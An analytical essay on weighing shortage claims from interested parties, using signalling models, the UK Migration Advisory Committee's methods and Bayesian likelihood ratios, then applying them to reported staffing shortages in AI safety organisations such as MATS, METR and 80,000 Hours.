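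In a simple version of the model, an association knows how many hard-to-fill posts its members have, while the government knows only that the number is between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. The association wants the government to believe the number is 10 higher than it is, and prefers the government's estimate to be as close to that target as possible. It can't credibly give an exact figure. If the government believed exact figures, an association with 40 such posts would claim 50, and the government would learn to subtract 10. The association would then add 20, and so on.

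But the association can credibly report either "few", meaning fewer than 30, or "many", meaning 30 or more. The government then assumes the midpoint of the reported range, which is 15 for "few" and 65 for "many". An association with exactly 30 posts wants the government to believe 40, which is 25 away from both midpoints, so it has no preference. With fewer than 30 posts it does better to say "few", and with more than 30 it does better to say "many", so it has no reason to lie about the range.

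The maximum number of ranges, *N*, is the largest whole number for which 2*N*(*N* − 1) times the desired exaggeration is less than 100.

| How much higher the association wants the government's estimate | Most ranges it can credibly distinguish |
|---|---|
| 1 post | 7 |
| 5 posts | 3 |
| 10 posts | 2 |
| 25 posts or more | 1 |

If there were only one range, the association would report it whatever the truth, so the government would learn nothing. The same is true of an organisation that always wants readers to believe in a larger shortage, however large they already think it is. Readers can also make reports uninformative by ignoring them, since an organisation that expects to be ignored has no reason to be accurate.

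*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats the two kinds of model as extremes with many possibilities between them. Most shortage reports fall somewhere in between. An organisation risks its reputation if it invents a survey, but very little if it calls an ordinary number of vacancies "critical". The counts of vacancies and refused offers therefore deserve more weight than the adjectives.

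### How Britain's migration advisers do it

When employers ask to recruit abroad, the British government has to judge whether workers are really in short supply. It takes advice from the Migration Advisory Committee, a Home Office-funded group of economists and migration experts. Since 2008, the committee has assessed shortages by comparing national statistics with evidence from employers, who can hire from abroad more easily if it agrees with them.

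The Migration Advisory Committee's *Assessing labour market shortages* (2017) describes the twelve indicators it originally chose.

| Type of indicator | Number | Examples | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers' survey answers | 3 | Vacancies that employers blame on a lack of skills | Employers choose what to report |
| Pay | 3 | Growth in hourly pay over one and three years | Pay also rises when workers become more productive |
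| Employment and hours | 4 | Growth in staff numbers and hours worked | After years of shortage, staff may be unable to work more overtime |
| Imbalance | 2 | How long vacancies last, vacancies per jobseeker | The official vacancy data ended in 2012 |

For most indicators, an occupation had to be at least 50 per cent above the median occupation to show signs of a shortage. If median pay growth was 2 per cent, for instance, the threshold was 3 per cent. The committee treated the statistics as evidence of a shortage if an occupation passed most of the indicators. It did not require all of them because labour markets react differently, and public-sector pay may rise slowly even when staff are scarce.

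In 2010 the committee fixed the thresholds at their 2008 levels. If the thresholds had kept moving with the median, a recession would have lowered both, and about as many occupations as before would have seemed short of workers. Because all three employer indicators came from the same survey, the majority rule could count any exaggeration by employers three times.

The Migration Advisory Committee's *SOL methodology review* explains that the committee later simplified the indicators. Its latest approach appears in *Temporary Shortage List* (2026), which considers which jobs below degree level should remain open to foreign recruits. For each occupation, the committee compared trends since 2019 with the national average, using hourly pay, weekly hours, the number of job adverts per 100 employees and how long adverts stayed up. It compared these figures with plans that government departments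 had written with help from employers, and with submissions from trade bodies and others.

Laboratory technicians were one of the occupations the committee rejected. Britain has about 77,000 of them, and employers had been bringing in about 79 a year on visas. The committee's own data showed little sign of a shortage. The department forecast one in its plan, but the committee noticed that the trainees already qualifying each year could fill almost the whole gap. Employers and others it spoke to said the main problem was keeping technicians, not finding them.

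A government advisory council then objected, citing a survey in which respondents reported a risk of shortages in specialised technician roles. The committee kept to its decision, which seems sound because many employers would report such a risk whether or not a shortage existed. The comparison with trainees is less conclusive than it looks, since some may take other jobs, as many engineering graduates do. But if trained technicians leave because of pay or conditions, better jobs would help more than easier recruitment abroad.

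The plan for marketing staff suggested that marketing vacancies were easier to fill than those in the wider economy, which was close to a statement against interest. The committee's data also showed that job adverts per 100 employees had fallen by more than half since 2022. The committee rejected the occupation, although employers had been using about 1,000 visas a year for it.

The committee also treated silence as informative, much as Milgrom and Roberts would recommend. Departments sent no plan for 36 of the 82 occupations, and the committee took this as a deliberate choice. This was reasonable because the committee was in regular contact with the departments and knew what they stood to gain. But some departments sent no plan because employers in those occupations rarely used visas. Those employers did not need the list, but they could still have had a shortage.

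The statistics were seldom conclusive, so the committee relied mainly on the plans, although it found their evidence of shortages generally weak. Portes told Parliament in *Written evidence submitted by Professor Jonathan Portes* that shortage decisions should reflect independent evidence. Small occupations may have very little of it. The committee had too little data on boat builders to identify a shortage clearly, and gave them the benefit of the doubt.

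The committee was lenient with other borderline cases too, and recommended 28 occupations for 18 months' access. A place on its list is therefore weak evidence of a shortage. Rejection on the shortage test is stronger evidence that there isn't one, and only seven occupations were rejected on that test. The committee also faces outside pressure, because it answers questions set by a government that wants employers to rely less on migration. It is too early to check its judgements against what happens next. In late November 2026, the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Sponsors Should Review The Need For TSL And ISL Roles* (2026) still treated the government's acceptance of the list as an assumption.

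### What to check in a report

A reader without the committee's resources can still estimate how easily an organisation could have reported a shortage when there was none.

A reader should first check how the report defines a shortage, because a definition that counts every vacancy makes finding a shortage almost certain. The report should state how long the posts have been open and whether employers have the money to fill them.

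A reader can next check whether the report states the pay on offer, because without it they can't tell a shortage from an unattractive job. Many of the plans sent to the Migration Advisory Committee presented competition from other industries as proof of a shortage, but did not always explain why employers could not raise wages, improve conditions or train people.

The sampling frame is the list of people or organisations the researchers chose from when deciding whom to ask. Suppose an association's members have 200 posts, 30 of them vacant, while other employers have 300 posts, 6 of them vacant. Even if every member replied, a survey of members would find a vacancy rate of 15 per cent, while the rate for the whole field is about 7 per cent.

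A low response rate, like the ITAA's 14 per cent, can distort the result in the same way. Volunteers are even harder to generalise from. The Migration Advisory Committee received 31 online submissions that together made 167 cases for listing an occupation, but declined to generalise from them because the respondents had selected themselves.

Raw data let readers apply their own definitions and find results that the authors did not stress. A table or appendix may also contain statements that go against the publisher's interest and that the summary leaves out. An organisation that promises in advance to publish its results, whatever they show, gives up the chance to pick the most favourable of several analyses.

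A reader can find shared sources by tracing each important number back to whoever first collected it. If three reports take their number from one survey, they count as one piece of evidence about the size of the shortage. Forecasts can also count the same demand twice. For example, the Migration Advisory Committee was unsure whether some estimates for whole occupations already included the workers in separate estimates for particular projects.

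Past accuracy is useful only if the record includes the years without a shortage. Imagine that an association warns of a shortage every year for ten years, and that four of those years have one. It has never missed a shortage, but readers learn nothing from its warnings because it would have issued them anyway. A second association warns in three of the four shortage years and one of the other six. It is therefore 4.5 times as likely to warn in a shortage year as in another year (a likelihood ratio of 4.5), so a reader who thought a shortage 50 per cent likely should raise that to about 82 per cent after its next warning. Ten years is a short record, though, and one more false alarm would cut this to 69 per cent.

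### Are the probabilities invented?

The 0.7 probability that an association would announce a non-existent shortage is a guess, and the method may make it look precise. Studies of sponsorship in medicine and economics give a rough idea of how strong such effects can be, but no one has measured them for shortage reports. The best approach is to try a range of values and see which conclusions hold across it.

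In the next table, the chance of reporting a real shortage stays at 0.95, while the chance of a false alarm and the reader's starting probability vary.

| Chance of a false alarm | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 21% | 51% | 81% |
| 0.7 | 25% | 58% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 66% | 88% |
| 0.3 | 44% | 76% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 70% | 90% | 97% |

The starting probability matters a great deal, so two readers who disagree about it will still disagree after reading the same report. But a report from a strongly interested party has a small effect whatever the starting probability. If the chance of a false alarm is 0.5 or more, the report can raise the probability by at most 16 percentage points. A reader who is unsure whether the chance of a false alarm is 0.6 or 0.8 can still be confident that the report should not change the probability much.

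The 14 per cent figure for a statement against interest is much less secure, because it depends on how often the source would deny a real shortage. The example put that chance at 0.05. At 0.01, the probability of a shortage after a denial would fall to 3 per cent. At 0.15, perhaps because the source had a second interest that the reader had overlooked, it would fall only to 33 per cent. Over the same range, the probability after a report of a shortage would stay between 55 and 59 per cent. A reader should therefore look hardest for hidden motives when an organisation seems to be arguing against its own interest.

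Many decisions do not need exact probabilities. A donor who thinks a shortage is 50 per cent likely, and would pay for a course only if a shortage were at least twice as likely as not, needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 2. If the source would almost always report a real shortage, the donor only has to judge whether it would report a shortage more than about half the time when none existed.

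The two simple rules also rely on invented probabilities. Readers who ignore a report are in effect assuming that its source was equally likely to publish it with or without a shortage. Those who judge only its content are in effect assuming that an interested party is no more likely than anyone else to raise a false alarm.

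## How well do the AI safety reports stand up to these tests?

Almost everyone who publishes evidence on staffing in AI safety stands to gain from a particular answer. Some reports still deserve weight because they include findings that are awkward for their publishers or data that readers can check. The claim that supervisors are scarce holds up fairly well, and METR's claim that it has enough money holds up better. In a December 2026 appeal, 80,000 Hours described most of the field's work as "badly understaffed" but offered almost no evidence.

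### Who produces the evidence

Several of the organisations that report shortages share donors. MATS Research thanks Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy for their funding. Without it, MATS could not run its next programmes or keep staff who were essential to its 2025 report. Coefficient Giving is also one of the biggest funders of 80,000 Hours, as the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez told listeners in *We need you — yes, you — to pivot to work on AI safety*.

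METR's listed funding sources include Longview's pooled funds, recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Astralis Foundation and the UK's AI Security Institute. The list does not name Coefficient Giving, but it ends with "many others". METR takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept gifts from employees of the leading ones, but those companies give it substantial free use of their models.

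Shared donors can affect the evidence even if they never tell anyone what to find. MATS interviewed unnamed funders and employers for its 2025 report, so some of its own donors may have taken part. If so, a donor could be given its own opinion about what the field lacks as a research finding, which could then help justify the next grant.

Most of these parties also have something to lose if readers believe in a shortage.

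| Who makes the claim | What they gain if readers believe it | What they could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Training programmes | Donations and applicants | Money for training juniors, if supervisors are what is missing |
| Funders | An explanation for good projects they did not fund | Confidence in their past spending on training |
| Career advisers | More users and a stronger case to donors | Users' trust, if few of them find jobs |
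| Evaluators seeking staff | More applicants | Donations, if money is not the problem |
| AI companies | More candidates for safety posts | Their reputation for having enough safety staff |
| Advocates of audits | Money to train auditors and write standards | Support for strict laws that nobody can carry out |
| Rejected applicants | Pressure on employers to consider them again | An explanation for rejection that does not reflect on them |

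AI companies pay for their own safety teams and have reason to impress investors and regulators. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*, OpenAI advertised a safety research post at $295,000 to $445,000 while preparing to sell shares to the public, when a credible safety operation could matter to investors. The advert suggests OpenAI had money for the post, but it can't show whether the company had trouble filling it.

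### Several reports from a few sources

Ryan Kidd of MATS contributed to three of the main documents. He guided and edited the report on the 2025 interviews, commented on *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, and shared data for *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. The review relies heavily on Kidd and MATS, except in its section on grantmakers, where it relies on people from Coefficient Giving. Julian Hazell, an important source for that section, also commented on the review. He now works for Astralis, one of METR's donors.

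Such reviewers know the subject and probably removed mistakes. But they are unlikely to object when a review repeats their own findings.

On the scarcity of senior researchers, the MATS interviews, the review and a later post based on the review amount to little more than one independent source.

Kidd's help matters less for the headcount, because MATS gains little from any particular total and McAleese published his tables and the code for his graphs. Readers can see, for example, that his non-technical table contains 45 organisations and 489 FTEs while his summary gives 49 and 500, though these discrepancies are small for a list based largely on guesses.

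McAleese also compared his 2022 model's prediction for 2025, which was 484 technical FTEs, with his new count of 604. This is a weak test because he made both estimates and had changed his method, but MATS never formally compared its 2024 report with what happened next. McAleese's openness strengthens the claim that about 1,100 people work at specialised organisations, although the figures for the large companies remain doubtful.

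### Too few supervisors

The main finding of the 2025 MATS interviews is that too few senior people have time to supervise juniors. This finding goes partly against MATS's interest, because a donor who believes it might reasonably stop paying to train more juniors.

It also suits MATS in two ways. If fellows struggle to find jobs because nobody can supervise them, their training is not to blame. MATS also argues that scarce supervision makes fellowships more important, because employers who cannot risk a bad hire want to see how a candidate works over several months.

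Its six recommendations lean the same way. They include longer assessments, standard evaluations by mentors, experience with large commercial codebases and placements in government, and a fellowship could provide most of these. None would directly add supervisors or reduce the number of juniors, though MATS hopes its trainees will eventually mentor others.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* does badly on several of the practical checks. MATS chose the organisations itself and didn't report the number of vacancies, the pay or how long posts took to fill. The report cites research by BlueDot as confirmation, but BlueDot also trains newcomers and has similar interests to MATS.

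Still, a programme that only wanted money to train juniors would be unlikely to focus its report on their poor prospects. The finding also fits the large gap between the numbers of fellows and new posts. On balance, the checks strengthen the claim that supervision limits hiring at technical organisations. They do not establish a shortage of supervisors in the strict sense, because there are no pay and vacancy data to show whether higher salaries would attract enough of them.

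### Money without people

METR was appealing for donations nine months before Beth Barnes said that it lacked people rather than money. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) estimated that each of the organization's three main areas of work could use about $5 million in 2026. METR later secured commitments worth almost five times the $15 million total, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, so the appeal is consistent with Barnes's statement.

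Barnes was speaking partly against her interest as a fundraiser, although METR continued to invite donations on its website.

Barnes's statement is much better evidence that METR had enough money than that able people were scarce. Suppose there was a 10 per cent chance that she would have said this if METR had been short of money, and a 60 per cent chance if it had plenty of money but trouble hiring. The likelihood ratio is 6, which would raise the probability that METR had enough money from 50 to 86 per cent. But she would probably have said the same whether the trouble came from a lack of able people, pay that included no shares or the requirement to work in Berkeley. If so, her statement doesn't help readers choose between these causes.

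Her colleague Neev Parikh was more specific. According to 金融界, he said a lack of people already limited how many questions METR could study, especially about how models reason internally. METR could make this claim easier to check by naming a funded project it postponed because it could not hire anyone for it.

By November, METR's technical staff included Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who had investigated OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. METR can evidently attract some well-known people. If he came from another safety organisation, however, METR's hire left a gap there, as one would expect if such people were scarce.

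The checks therefore strengthen the claim that METR has enough money but don't affect the claim that qualified people are scarce. Neither result applies to every evaluator. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, argues that non-profits helping the EU's AI Office enforce safety standards urgently need money. The needs it lists include $500,000 for FAR.AI to develop tests of whether models manipulate people, and $200,000 for Apart Research.

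Founders Pledge gains if donors think money is scarce, but a named project with a budget is easier to check than a general complaint. These organisations could also be short of money even though METR is not.

### A badly understaffed field

The December appeal by 80,000 Hours is openly meant to persuade. Rodriguez asked people who could work on AI safety to make a plan within a week and apply for several jobs before Christmas. She argued that AI companies might lose control of their models within 12 to 18 months, and that the coming year might be the last in which most people could make a difference.

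To support the claim about staffing, Rodriguez said that many organisations could not find the right people and that "serious money" was waiting for good projects. She gave no source for either statement and no figures for vacancies or pay. Her list of the most urgent work came from Claire Zabel of Coefficient Giving. Rodriguez disclosed that Coefficient Giving also funds some of the groups she later recommended.

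Rodriguez's examples of people who had changed career don't show how often such changes succeed, because 80,000 Hours chose them. One was a colleague who built a website to match people with jobs and was then hired to work on the 80,000 Hours job board. Another was a woman who had spent about 15 years running operations at an education company, and Rodriguez used her story to promote 80,000 Hours' automated career adviser.

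Rodriguez was more informative about failure. She warned that applicants might hear nothing back, and said her colleagues fairly often saw people drop out once they realised how much work the change would take. A career adviser gains little by admitting this. Her account suggests that the field has more interested people than it can easily use, which is consistent with the evidence from applications and fellowships.

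The arithmetic in Zabel's argument about timing is correct. If changing career takes three months and only a year remains, the person has nine months of useful work left, and waiting another month loses 11 per cent of it. That percentage is the same whatever the chance of finding a job, but readers need to know that chance before deciding whether to try. If one person in four succeeds within three months and the others never do, each attempt produces an average of 2¼ months' work.

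Slow hiring makes it more urgent to start a career change but reduces the benefit of making one. One professional in the earlier interviews spent eight months in one hiring process. Someone who needed eight months to change career would have only four useful months left, and would lose a quarter of them by starting a month later. Rodriguez also asked people to leave work on problems such as global health and animal welfare, so a fair comparison has to include the good they would have done there.

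The appeal adds no new evidence of a shortage. Its advice could still be right if the dangers are as near as Rodriguez believes, because even a small chance of helping might then be reason enough to follow it. The appeal may also reach some of the experienced people the field needs, although employers often fail to recognise them.

### Fieldbuilders, grantmakers and auditors

The claim that the field lacks fieldbuilders holds up less well. The spring 2026 review makes this claim, but its author had trained as a fieldbuilder and could benefit if employers thought fieldbuilders were scarce. She also softened the claim when readers challenged it. Even so, employers may still need organisers who know AI safety well.

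She is more credible on other subjects because she admitted that she had no solid evidence of a shortage of founders, even though a shortage would have strengthened her case for more training and support.

Much of the evidence that grantmakers are scarce comes from grantmakers, who have reason to blame missed opportunities on a lack of time rather than poor judgement. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* includes one grantmaker's argument that political advocacy experience is less useful in the job than critics think. The paper discloses that this person became a grantmaker early in their career, so readers can see why the argument might appeal to that person, and the tests give no reason to revise it.

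The warnings about auditors come partly from people who want strict audits. The warnings are a little more credible because they give opponents a reason to delay those audits. But they also support paying for the work that organisations such as AVERI do. Without a count of vacant posts, this claim is unchanged too.

### Who gains from denying a shortage?

AI safety has no obvious equivalent of the union-backed think tank that challenged employers' claims about American engineers.

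AI companies come closest to having a motive to deny a shortage. They want to appear to have enough safety staff, and they disputed the Bloomberg column's low count. 金融界 also says companies might have to slow their releases if too few researchers could assess new models in time. A company that feared such a delay would benefit from insisting that there were enough evaluators. But the same companies need recruits, and according to Irwin, AI firms joined safety advocates in praising the audit section of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress.

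Charities in other fields could lose staff to appeals such as the one by 80,000 Hours, so they have a reason to question it. But they have no access to safety employers' hiring records. Established safety researchers might prefer fewer competitors, but they also need people to run their experiments.

Rejected applicants have the most direct reason to dispute what employers say. In comments on *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, one reader objected that most fellowships and jobs were in the United States and Europe, which leaves out most of the world's researchers. Another complained that employers favoured people with credentials from Western institutions. The first objection is easy to check against job adverts. Neither reader could know how many other rejected applicants were able to do the work.

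Employers' records would therefore hold the best evidence against a shortage, but employers gain from the claim that people are scarce. Readers can infer less from their silence than they could in Milgrom and Roberts's model, because small organisations may never have compiled the figures and all employers have to protect applicants' privacy.

### Designing an independent study

A better study would start from a list of employers that no training programme or donor had drawn up. McAleese's tables contain just over 100 active employers, few enough for researchers to contact them all. To find those he missed, researchers could make a second list from job adverts and the affiliations on published papers.

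Comparing the lists would also show roughly how many employers are missing from both. Suppose the first list has 100 employers, the second has 80, and 60 appear on both. The first list then includes three-quarters of the employers on the second. If it includes the same share of all employers, there are about 133 in total. The true number would probably be higher, because small groups are likely to be missing from both lists.

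Researchers should ask about every post that employers had money for in a given year, not just those open on the day of the survey. Suppose an employer fills 12 posts one after another, taking a month over each, and leaves a thirteenth empty all year. On any given day, two posts are open, including the thirteenth. A survey of open posts would therefore make half the jobs look hard to fill, although the employer filled 12 of the 13 in a month each.

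For each post, the study should record when the employer approved the money, the full pay including shares, how many people passed each stage, every offer and refusal, and the date someone started work. Researchers should define a shortage before they see the data, for example as a post that stayed open for more than six months at pay no more than 10 per cent below that of similar jobs. They should report senior and junior posts separately. If MATS is right, senior posts will stay open longer, and employers will turn away juniors who passed the tests because nobody can supervise them.

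A high response rate is essential. Even if the replies covered 240 of 300 funded posts, and 10 per cent of those 240 met the definition, the true rate could be anywhere from 8 to 28 per cent, depending on the other 60. Researchers could narrow this range by taking a random sample of the employers who didn't reply and making a special effort to get answers from them.

The study should also follow rejected applicants. With their consent, researchers could find out what the rejected finalists for each post, and a random sample of those rejected earlier, were doing 18 months later. Assessors could compare their work with that of the people hired, without knowing whose was whose. If the rejected finalists' work was about as good, the problem would more likely be the employers' tests or standards than a lack of able people. Some rejected applicants will have had no chance to do similar work, so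 researchers may need to pay them to complete a short research task.

A neutral funder would be hard to find because Coefficient Giving provides so much of the field's charitable money. A public statistics agency or labour economists from outside AI safety could run the study. If a donor or AI company with a stake in the answer had to fund it, that funder should pay in full in advance and give up any right to review the results before publication. Employers should give up that right too, since they would supply the data.

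The researchers should publish their data so that others can apply a different definition of a shortage. But in such a small field, a reader could identify some employers from a job title and salary alone. The public version could group similar jobs and give pay in bands, and outside analysts could check the full records under a confidentiality agreement. The questionnaire would contain no identifying details, so the researchers could publish it in full.
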